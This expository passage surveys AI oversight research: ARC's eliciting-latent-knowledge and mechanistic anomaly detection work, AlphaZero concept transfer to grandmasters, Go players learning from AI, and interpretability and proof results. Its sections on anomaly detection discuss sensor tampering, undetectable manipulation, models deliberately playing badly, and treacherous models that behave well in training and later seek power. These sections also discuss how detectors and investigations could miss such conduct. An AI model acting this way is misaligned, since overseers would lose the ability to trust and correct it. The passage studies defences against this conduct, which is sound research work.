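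### Manipulation that nobody would notice

An overseer can tell that the person they will be tomorrow has eaten and hasn't been shot, but may not be able to tell that someone has manipulated that person. Narrow elicitation would reveal that people who look happy on camera are really dead, but Christiano and colleagues concede that it would not report manipulation that works in ways the overseer can't understand. If a clever plan affects the overseer through a mechanism they have no concept of, the model may describe the effect as chance, as it did with Bob's choice of 7.

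In one example, a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advert. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong. An AI that judged outcomes by the viewer's eventual opinion would conclude that making paperclips had been right.

The proposed remedy assumes that manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it. The viewer could have seen many other adverts and had no reason to prefer any of them. Suppose the AI predicts what would follow from each of a thousand adverts, and in 999 cases the viewer ends up thinking the paperclip project is a bad idea. The AI gives the remaining case little weight because its outcome differs from those of futures that looked just as good beforehand. Nobody has to know how the advert in that case worked, or even that it was manipulative.

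Christiano and colleagues call this their best guess and expect it to need much more work. If the marketer is another AI, the overseer's AI has to consider what else the marketer might have done, but it may be able to reason about a rival AI only in general terms. Christiano and colleagues think such counterfactual questions could well remain open even after someone solves narrow elicitation.

The comparison can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people think clearly only in air much like today's, and most other mixtures would slowly drive them mad without obvious signs. If the AI compared many possible atmospheres, sanity would be the exception, and the method would treat it as suspect. Christiano and colleagues would add a presumption in favour of conditions like those people have always lived in. They don't think anyone would need to know why the other atmospheres are harmful. This seems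 right for air, but less so for a new medium of communication, where someone would have to decide which similarities to the past matter for sound thinking.

### Checking whether a model has its usual reasons

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano described a different approach to the SmartVault. Developers collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond because it really is in the vault, and find an explanation of how the predictor computes its forecasts in those cases. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, they test whether the same explanation applies, and avoid the plan if it does not. They don't have to locate the concept "diamond" inside the model or, when the explanation fails, work out what happened instead.

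Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but this time it stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as an anomaly, because a diamond's atoms ordinarily stay in place under small disturbances, and the swap was a very large disturbance.

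Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, which can occur even when the input seems innocent. Christiano hoped it would also catch a model that behaves well in training and later acts against people.

A real predictor will have many mechanisms behind the same forecast, and developers won't know which of them involve tampering. Christiano's rule needs only an upper limit on the share of safe-looking training forecasts that tampering could explain. Suppose, using invented figures, that an undisturbed diamond accounts for 99.7 per cent of these forecasts, a successful defence against a robber for 0.2 per cent, and tampering for 0.1 per cent. If developers are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.15 per cent, they consider every set of mechanisms that explains at least 99.85 per cent of the forecasts, and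 accept a new forecast only if all those sets explain it. Every such set includes both the undisturbed diamond and the defence, but one of them leaves out tampering. The rule therefore accepts a forecast that a new defence explains and rejects one that only new tampering explains.

With a looser limit of 0.5 per cent, the undisturbed diamond would be enough by itself, and the rule would reject the defence as well. If nobody attempted a robbery during training, the rule would reject the defence at any limit. Christiano considered this a severe problem, since an AI's clever new solution could look as suspicious as tampering. Commenting on Christiano's post, Vaniver argued that in the important cases, people typically want an AI to act for unusual reasons.

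Christiano suggested supplementing the camera with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is still there, the sensors agree for that reason, whether nobody came or the AI stopped a thief. If a robber has faked both readings, they agree for some other reason. A test of why the sensors agree might therefore accept a new defence by the AI and still reject faked readings. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it understood explanations better.

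In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, expected false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. He acknowledged that this was hard to argue about when nobody had a working algorithm. He also saw a problem with catching a treacherous model, since it could behave well in training and betray people later for the same reason, to gain power.

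### Explanations that no person reads

The scheme needs a definition of "explanation" precise enough for a computer to use. ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity from the structure of a calculation and treats parts of the calculation as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong when more of the structure is taken into account.

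ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that signals a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds once in a million cases, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three chances separately would take about three million.

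ARC expects explanations of real networks to be as large as the networks and perhaps just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would read the explanation and return an estimate. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek.

ARC measures progress against what it calls the matching sampling principle. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The principle holds that every network has a reasonably short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately in about the same time. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from examples, a requirement that ARC hasn't formally defined. To stop the explanation from simply containing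 the answer, ARC tests the algorithm on a family of questions.

A more practical version requires that finding the explanation take at most a constant factor longer than training the network. If the two took equally long, the developer's computing bill would double. ARC calls this a small price for avoiding catastrophe, but it is far more than the slight overhead Christiano and colleagues allowed for a competitive method in 2021. In exchange, nobody would have to learn new concepts.

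Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. Replying to a comment on his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, he said that an explanation of a chess program would not let anyone teach a person the rules of chess, and would never include a statement that the program wasn't "trying". But it should lower the estimate of the program's chance of winning in positions where the program had decided to play badly. Similarly, overseers could ask how likely an incident would be to look horribly wrong if they investigated it, and the estimate would jump when a model attempted a takeover.

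Like narrow elicitation, this approach uses a question overseers already understand. It doesn't work if the AI systems taking over would also deceive the investigators. Christiano suggested asking about a very thorough investigation with all AI systems shut down, but acknowledged that this would still be "far from bulletproof".

### What researchers have shown so far

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of wide, simple networks with random parameters without running them, and its estimates are more accurate than sampling. ARC compares this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure that the explanation has to capture. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher describes the hope of monitoring training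 and recording this structure as it appears.

An earlier project estimated the chance of very rare outputs from language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks.

ARC's *AlgZoo* collects trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters to test whether researchers can explain a network completely. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, the largest one that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Christiano wrote in 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter claimed to have explained several of them, including one with 432 parameters, but has kept the code private.

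Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If the approach fails, he says, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

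Other researchers have tested anomaly detection without waiting for a theory of explanation. *MAD research update* describes how a team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models in 2023 to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The team had strong early results in telling the two kinds of behaviour apart. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that the team also tried methods that use more of the model's mechanism, but none consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

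*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) has similarly mixed results, with detectors that worked very well on some tasks but not on others. The setting is also easy in some respects, because the developers planted the unusual behaviour themselves and a detector might succeed by responding to the name Bob rather than to the change in how the model reaches its answer.

### The case for new concepts

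An anomaly detector is of limited use if overseers can't investigate its alarms. In his 2026 announcement, Christiano worries that people may be unable to tell whether AI assistants have found a real threat or are raising a false alarm. Overseers could face the same problem if they can't understand the detector's explanations. They could reject every plan it flags, but if Matolcsi is right about false alarms, they would reject many good ones too. To overrule an alarm safely, they would have to understand something about what the model was doing.

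One commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubted that any account of a model's computation could show which parts matter to people. Following an instruction literally may be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on what the person wanted and on facts that aren't in the model. Overseers have to supply these distinctions, and narrow elicitation limits them to distinctions they can already make.

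Overseers have less need to learn a model's concepts when only the means of harm are unfamiliar. Overseers who thought bad air caused disease would have no concept of bacteria, so they couldn't ask whether a medicine would breed resistant ones. They could still ask whether people would recover from infections in fifty years, and an honest model that could predict that far ahead would give them the warning they needed.

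Unfamiliar outcomes are a more serious difficulty. Suppose an AI plans to gain influence on people's behalf by running billions of simulated workers. Every person is safe and well fed, and the sensors are accurate. Whether the plan is an atrocity depends on whether the workers can suffer, and the overseers may lack the concepts to tell whether they can. Christiano and colleagues accept that judging unfamiliar life may require new concepts. In this case, people can't leave the judgement to wiser successors, because any answer they reach would come too late for the workers.

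A defender of the narrow view could tell overseers to reject any plan that creates beings whose moral status they can't assess. Overseers can already ask whether a plan does this. The rule would put them at a disadvantage if rivals didn't follow it, and it could exclude many useful plans if the moral status of ordinary AI systems were itself in doubt. But learning new concepts helps only if people can do it before they have to decide, and an AI that teaches people how to think about minds has more chances to manipulate them than one that only reports whether they are safe.

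Narrow elicitation also doesn't remove the need for people to learn. The people at the end of the chain of delegation are supposed to understand things that no one understands now, and some of their concepts may come from machines. If the early part of the plan works, they can take generations to learn them.

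## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

Chess programs have been stronger than any human player since the late 1990s, so chess is a good way to test whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world. They published the work as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), after releasing an earlier version as a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

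The study tests the central idea of microscope AI directly, because the researchers extracted concepts from the network's activations without knowing beforehand what they would be. They looked for knowledge encoded in AlphaZero that people lack, whether wholly new ideas or new ways of combining familiar ones.

### Finding a direction in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The search procedure then uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue.

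A direction in the network is a set of weights, one for each neuron. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that the weighted sum of the neurons' activations is higher when the concept is more strongly present. Many earlier studies support this assumption, but a search that relies on it will miss any concept the network stores in another way.

If researchers have labelled examples of a concept, they can look for a direction that separates the positions with it from those without it. Nobody has labels for an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead. From a given position, they took the line of play that the search favoured and several lines that it rated worse. If AlphaZero favours a line because it leads to more of something, such as active pieces, then the weighted sum should be higher along that line than along the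 others. They therefore looked for the weights v that

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the favoured line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the list after t moves of a worse line that branches off at step j. The dot means multiplying each weight by its activation and adding up the results. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. If AlphaZero is trying to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. (A working version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides, since otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy every condition.)

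Suppose a network has three neurons, with activations of (3, 5, 2) on the favoured line and (3, 1, 4) on a worse one, and the weighted sum of the activations must be at least 1 higher on the favoured line. The solution with the smallest total absolute weight is 0.25 on the second neuron. A second comparison might be (2, 4, 1) against (2, 4, 3). The second neuron's activation is the same on both of these lines, so the smallest solution that satisfies both comparisons is a weight of −0.5 on the third neuron. Each extra comparison rules out directions that fitted the earlier ones by accident. The problem is also convex, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

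To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version's Elo rating was 75 points higher, which means it should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. The disagreements therefore involved things AlphaZero had learned late.

They also compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with its activations on grandmasters' games. In one late layer with 16,384 neurons, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human games along 7,857. The board positions themselves varied along nearly the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, although the number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

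### Fewer than two candidates in a hundred

The search produced many directions that were useless for teaching, because they represented concepts people already had or fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues removed these with two automatic filters.

The teachability filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, the researchers collected prototypes, positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's favoured line from a worse one. They used an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero from its training as the student, choosing the latest one that agreed with the final version on the best move less than 20 per cent of the time. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. In the examples they report, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved students' performance on the concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000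 steps of ordinary training would have. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

To filter for novelty, the researchers reconstructed each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was more accurate regardless of how many directions they used.

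The first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. At these rates, 24 out of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The researchers eventually taught 13 concepts, a number that would require about 740 candidates.

This adds little to the human work of finding concepts, because computers generated and rejected the candidates. People would have much more work if they had to inspect 57 directions for each one worth teaching. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6 per cent rejection rate to their rule for choosing a student, and they don't separate candidates that the student failed to learn from those unsuitable for other reasons. The figures therefore don't mean that people could learn only 2 per cent of what AlphaZero knows.

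The filters limit what an overseer can learn from the experiment. A chess teacher can replace a concept that is hard to teach with another, but someone checking a model's plan may need a concept that failed the filter, because the plan depends on it.

### Four players and 103 scored puzzles

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a review of the preprint published on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues place them in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. The published scores don't show which player got which result.

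Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they had a fixed amount of time to study AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

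An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Player | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

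The players called some of AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a position as very complicated. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which gives White the better position if the pawn has advanced but a lost one if it hasn't. In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before and two of the four afterwards.

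Schut and colleagues had difficulty describing the concept. They describe it as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they acknowledge that it isn't clear what the two positions have in common. A graph of how the concept relates to human ones links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrows it down only slightly.

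The study taught the concepts through examples, as chess coaches often do, instead of describing them in words. Each concept needed only four worked examples, though the learners had already spent most of their lives on chess. A player who only has to choose a move has little need for a description. But an overseer who rejected a plan because of a concept they couldn't describe would be asking colleagues to trust their intuition.

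### What the players may have learned

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. But they also report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after studying, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation.

That standard error looks too small. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. The smallest standard error consistent with these counts is about 0.3. The average gain per concept is at best a little over two and a half times that, so it may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the published standard error. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18. Nearly half of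 the total gain also comes from the player who started at zero and could not have done worse.

Even if the players really improved, it might not have been because they learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues note that the second phase may have primed players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that elite players routinely look for such moves anyway, but accept that they can't tell how much priming contributed. Their argument isn't fully convincing, because these players had missed three-quarters of the first puzzles despite that habit, and studying AlphaZero's answers would show anyone what sort of move to expect.

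A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, then took the same final test as the other players, could have separated the two explanations. The researchers made this comparison with the student networks and found that prototypes of a concept taught it better than random positions did. But the networks that studied prototypes also got better at random positions, so the prototypes taught something general as well.

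Another explanation for the players' mistakes, from the Lichess review, is that strong players often see an idea on the board but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. On this account, AlphaZero found the bishop manoeuvre because it calculates better. This could explain why the players missed so many puzzles at first. It doesn't explain so easily why they did better on new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions, since their ability to calculate should have been the same. The explanation could still hold if they had learned which lines deserved more of their time, but learning where to look may be a large part of having a concept in chess.

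Schut and colleagues didn't test whether grandmasters can improve their own play by observing AlphaZero use these concepts, although *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, says they can. The players played no games and took no later test, and all the puzzles came from positions where the researchers already knew that the concept applied. In a real game, a player would also have to recognize when to use it.

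Chess players can also test what they are taught. A grandmaster who doubts the queen sacrifice can play out the position against another strong program and see who wins, but the SmartVault's overseers have no comparable test. Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded misleading people either, since it was trained only to win games and its training never involved human students.

Schut and colleagues recruited grandmasters because they thought people at the frontier of human knowledge would be most able to go beyond it. The result therefore provides little evidence about ordinary players, and the researchers expect that other people might need different teaching. They also think that players might learn more with unlimited time, or by trying their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it had rejected them, so the experiment may underestimate what the best players could learn.

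### Human concepts in a chess transformer

Much of what AlphaZero represents is already familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) decoded many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though it was trained without any human games.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts at different depths in another chess program. This program is an 18-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's activations on positions labelled by experts. In the early layers, their best method was right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time for well-defined concepts.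 By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent if half of the positions contained the concept.

They then tried Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so that memorized openings are useless. They had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. With their best method, classifiers trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions for all six concepts:

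| Concept | Standard chess (%) | Chess960 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) | 83.6 | 72.4 |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in classifier accuracy on Chess960 as 10 to 20 per cent, but it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points across their three methods. They conclude that the model relies on memorized patterns instead of abstract understanding. The model's play supports this, since its Elo rating drops from 2750 in standard chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960. The classifiers are weaker evidence, because one trained only on standard positions may pick up on features peculiar to them and then fail on Chess960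 even if the network represents the concept well. Classifiers trained only on Chess960 were often even less accurate, but they had only 240 positions to learn from.

It is also unclear what replaces the human concepts in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien", but they looked for only six human concepts and found that these become harder to detect near the output, where the network selects a move. The deeper layers could represent something people would find useful, or a jumble of details relevant to one move. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's late layers for new concepts, and their low yield is consistent with a mixture of the two.

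Chess960 would be a good test for human learners too, because grandmasters who had learned a principle from AlphaZero should be able to apply it from an unfamiliar starting position. If they had instead learned to recognize certain arrangements of pieces, their advantage should shrink, as the classifiers' did.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Studies of the board game Go cover far more people than the chess experiment, and they use real games. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 with moves that struck professionals as bizarre. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move. Professionals could study the published games immediately, but they couldn't run a comparable program until about 2017.

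*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used this delay to separate the effect of seeing an AI's moves from the effect of seeing its reasoning. Across 1.3 million decisions by professional players, the players' choices came to resemble the AI's only after they could observe its reasoning as well as its moves. The writer Henrik Karlsson notes that the change came 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, at about the time of Leela Zero, an open-source program. Tools built on Leela Zero let players see its reasoning as it chose a move.

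The researchers also compared players who had access to these programs with players who did not. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effects on elite players, identifies the second group as Go players in the Korean Army. The army players' decisions didn't improve significantly, while their peers' decisions did. This makes it unlikely that all players were simply getting better at the time. The AlphaZero study had no comparison of this kind.

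It is less clear that the players learned the reasons for the AI's moves. Open-source programs showed them an AI's analysis, but also let them ask about any position as often as they liked. Karlsson suggests that this mass exposure may have mattered too. The army players lacked both the analysis and the exposure, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The measure of learning has a similar limitation. In an earlier version of the work, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), Shin, Kim and Kim also tested their measure on a professional match in which a player had cheated with an AI's help. A measure suited to detecting both learning and cheating can show that someone is playing more like an AI, but not whether they understand why the moves are good. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how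 often human moves match an AI's, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions and passing them on.

Go players improved, whichever way they learned. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) reports that Choi and colleagues examined nearly 750,000 moves. According to *Computers and chess masters*, they found that decision quality had been fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of 2 points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

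Another study covers 71 years of play and more than 5.8 million decisions. *Unleashing human potential*, City University of Hong Kong's summary of the research, reports that human Go players improved after AlphaGo and that novel moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Players may have understood enough to invent their own strategies, or they may have copied moves from programs that were new to the record of human games.

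The AlphaZero experiment is stronger on this point, because its final puzzles were new to the players, so they couldn't have memorized the answers. The Go studies have the larger samples, the comparison group and the evidence of better play, but they offer less support for microscope AI because the players used the programs as oracles. The professionals seem to have learned something just from seeing the programs' working.

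Learning from Go programs did not bring human players close to the programs' level. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, whereas no human has exceeded 3,900. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

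## New concepts from scientific, mathematical and language models

Outside games, people can rarely test a concept as quickly as they can by playing out a chess position. A biologist may need years of clinical studies to find out whether a pattern inside a model reflects a disease. Mathematicians can use a computer to check a proof, but may still not understand why the theorem is true. If a language model has its own concept of a good answer, it isn't obvious how to check whether a person has understood it.

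### A hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease

Researchers have tried something very like the imaginary search for signs of Alzheimer's that illustrated microscope AI earlier. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. The company then built a classifier that uses Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA in the blood. The classifier performed well, but it might have been using any of far too many signals to test in a laboratory.

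Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the interpretability company investigated which information a classifier based on the model Pleiades uses to detect Alzheimer's. The team first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer, which accurately predicted a DNA fragment's methylation and length but not its position in the genome. Because probes can't show whether the classifier uses the information they detect, the team then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

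To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers built a simple formula from fragment lengths. They took seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that most consistently separated patients from healthy people. They developed the formula using data from 81 people, about half of them patients, and tested it on 25 people from another study. They also built similar formulas from signals that other researchers had proposed. The score below is the chance that a formula ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

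| Signals in the formula | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are very wide because the test included only 25 people. The interval for fragment length starts just above chance and overlaps considerably with the other two, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may predict the diagnosis either because of the disease or because of how the data were collected. The classifier that identified fish by anglers' fingers relied on a quirk of data collection. Testing on a separate study gives some protection against this, but only experiments could establish a biological mechanism. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way, and the trade publication GEN reports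 that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

Describing its own work on its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's is a new hypothesis, but it uses concepts biologists already had. Cancer researchers, for example, already use fragment lengths to look for early tumours. The team also found that Pleiades represents lengths along a U-shaped curve, which bends differently around 167 DNA letters. Biologists already knew that this is the length of DNA wrapped around one protein spool in a cell's nucleus plus the stretch linking it to the next, so the team had rediscovered a known concept inside the model.

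Learning the claim therefore took almost no effort, since any geneticist can understand it in a minute. The effort went into finding the signal and will go into checking it. This use of a model as a microscope falls near the peak of Olah's curve, where a model's concepts resemble human ones. It is a promising use of interpretability, but it doesn't show whether biologists could learn a concept they lacked.

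### Hundreds of proofs in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It grouped them into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. They report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent.

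Some of the claims are about famous problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists one about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. If correct, the result would prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics.

OpenAI also published machine-checked versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or 42 per cent, have one, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives 42 per cent as the share of the main results. The total was 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about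 OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others.

Mathematicians are reading this model's written output, not its activations, so they are using it as an oracle that gives its working along with its answers. The release is still a large natural experiment in whether experts can learn what a machine has found.

### Why a checked proof may explain nothing

A Lean proof is a long sequence of steps, and the software checks that each one follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps. It can do this without identifying which steps contain the main idea or explaining why anyone would think of them. If every step is valid, the theorem follows, even if no person has read the proof.

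A proof by computer search can lack the concept that explains the result, as a standard puzzle shows. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. A computer can prove this is impossible by trying every arrangement. A person can see why by looking at the colours. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both arguments prove the same theorem, but someone who knows about the colours can immediately rule out many other boards, whereas the computer would have to search again for each one.

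The gap can be even wider when the Lean proof differs from the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team later showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are learning an argument that Lean has not checked.

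Even the certificate depends on a person confirming that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the October release that nobody had yet done this.

An overseer can rely on a certificate instead of understanding, much as they can with narrow elicitation. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it without learning how the proof works. But this works only if someone can state the question formally, and nobody knows how to express a claim like "the diamond is still in the vault" in Lean.

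### How much mathematicians have digested

Nearly two months after the release, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work. He could use the result without having learnt what made it work, and he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which had not yet passed review. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, reports his remarks.

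Poor writing is part of the problem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". OpenAI itself calls the manuscripts raw research data. Only ten of the 372 families come with summaries of the model's reasoning, so readers have little evidence of how the model reached its arguments in the other 362.

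Other mathematicians immediately recognized ideas in the solutions. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he was stunned to find this trick, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two very different problems. Similarly, Scientific American reports that the key step in an earlier result by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the 2019 paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

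These cases suggest that some of the difficulty comes from new combinations of known ideas, not from concepts people lack. Sauer could see what the model had done because he already knew the trick. Someone outside his field would have to learn it first, and might not notice that it was the important part.

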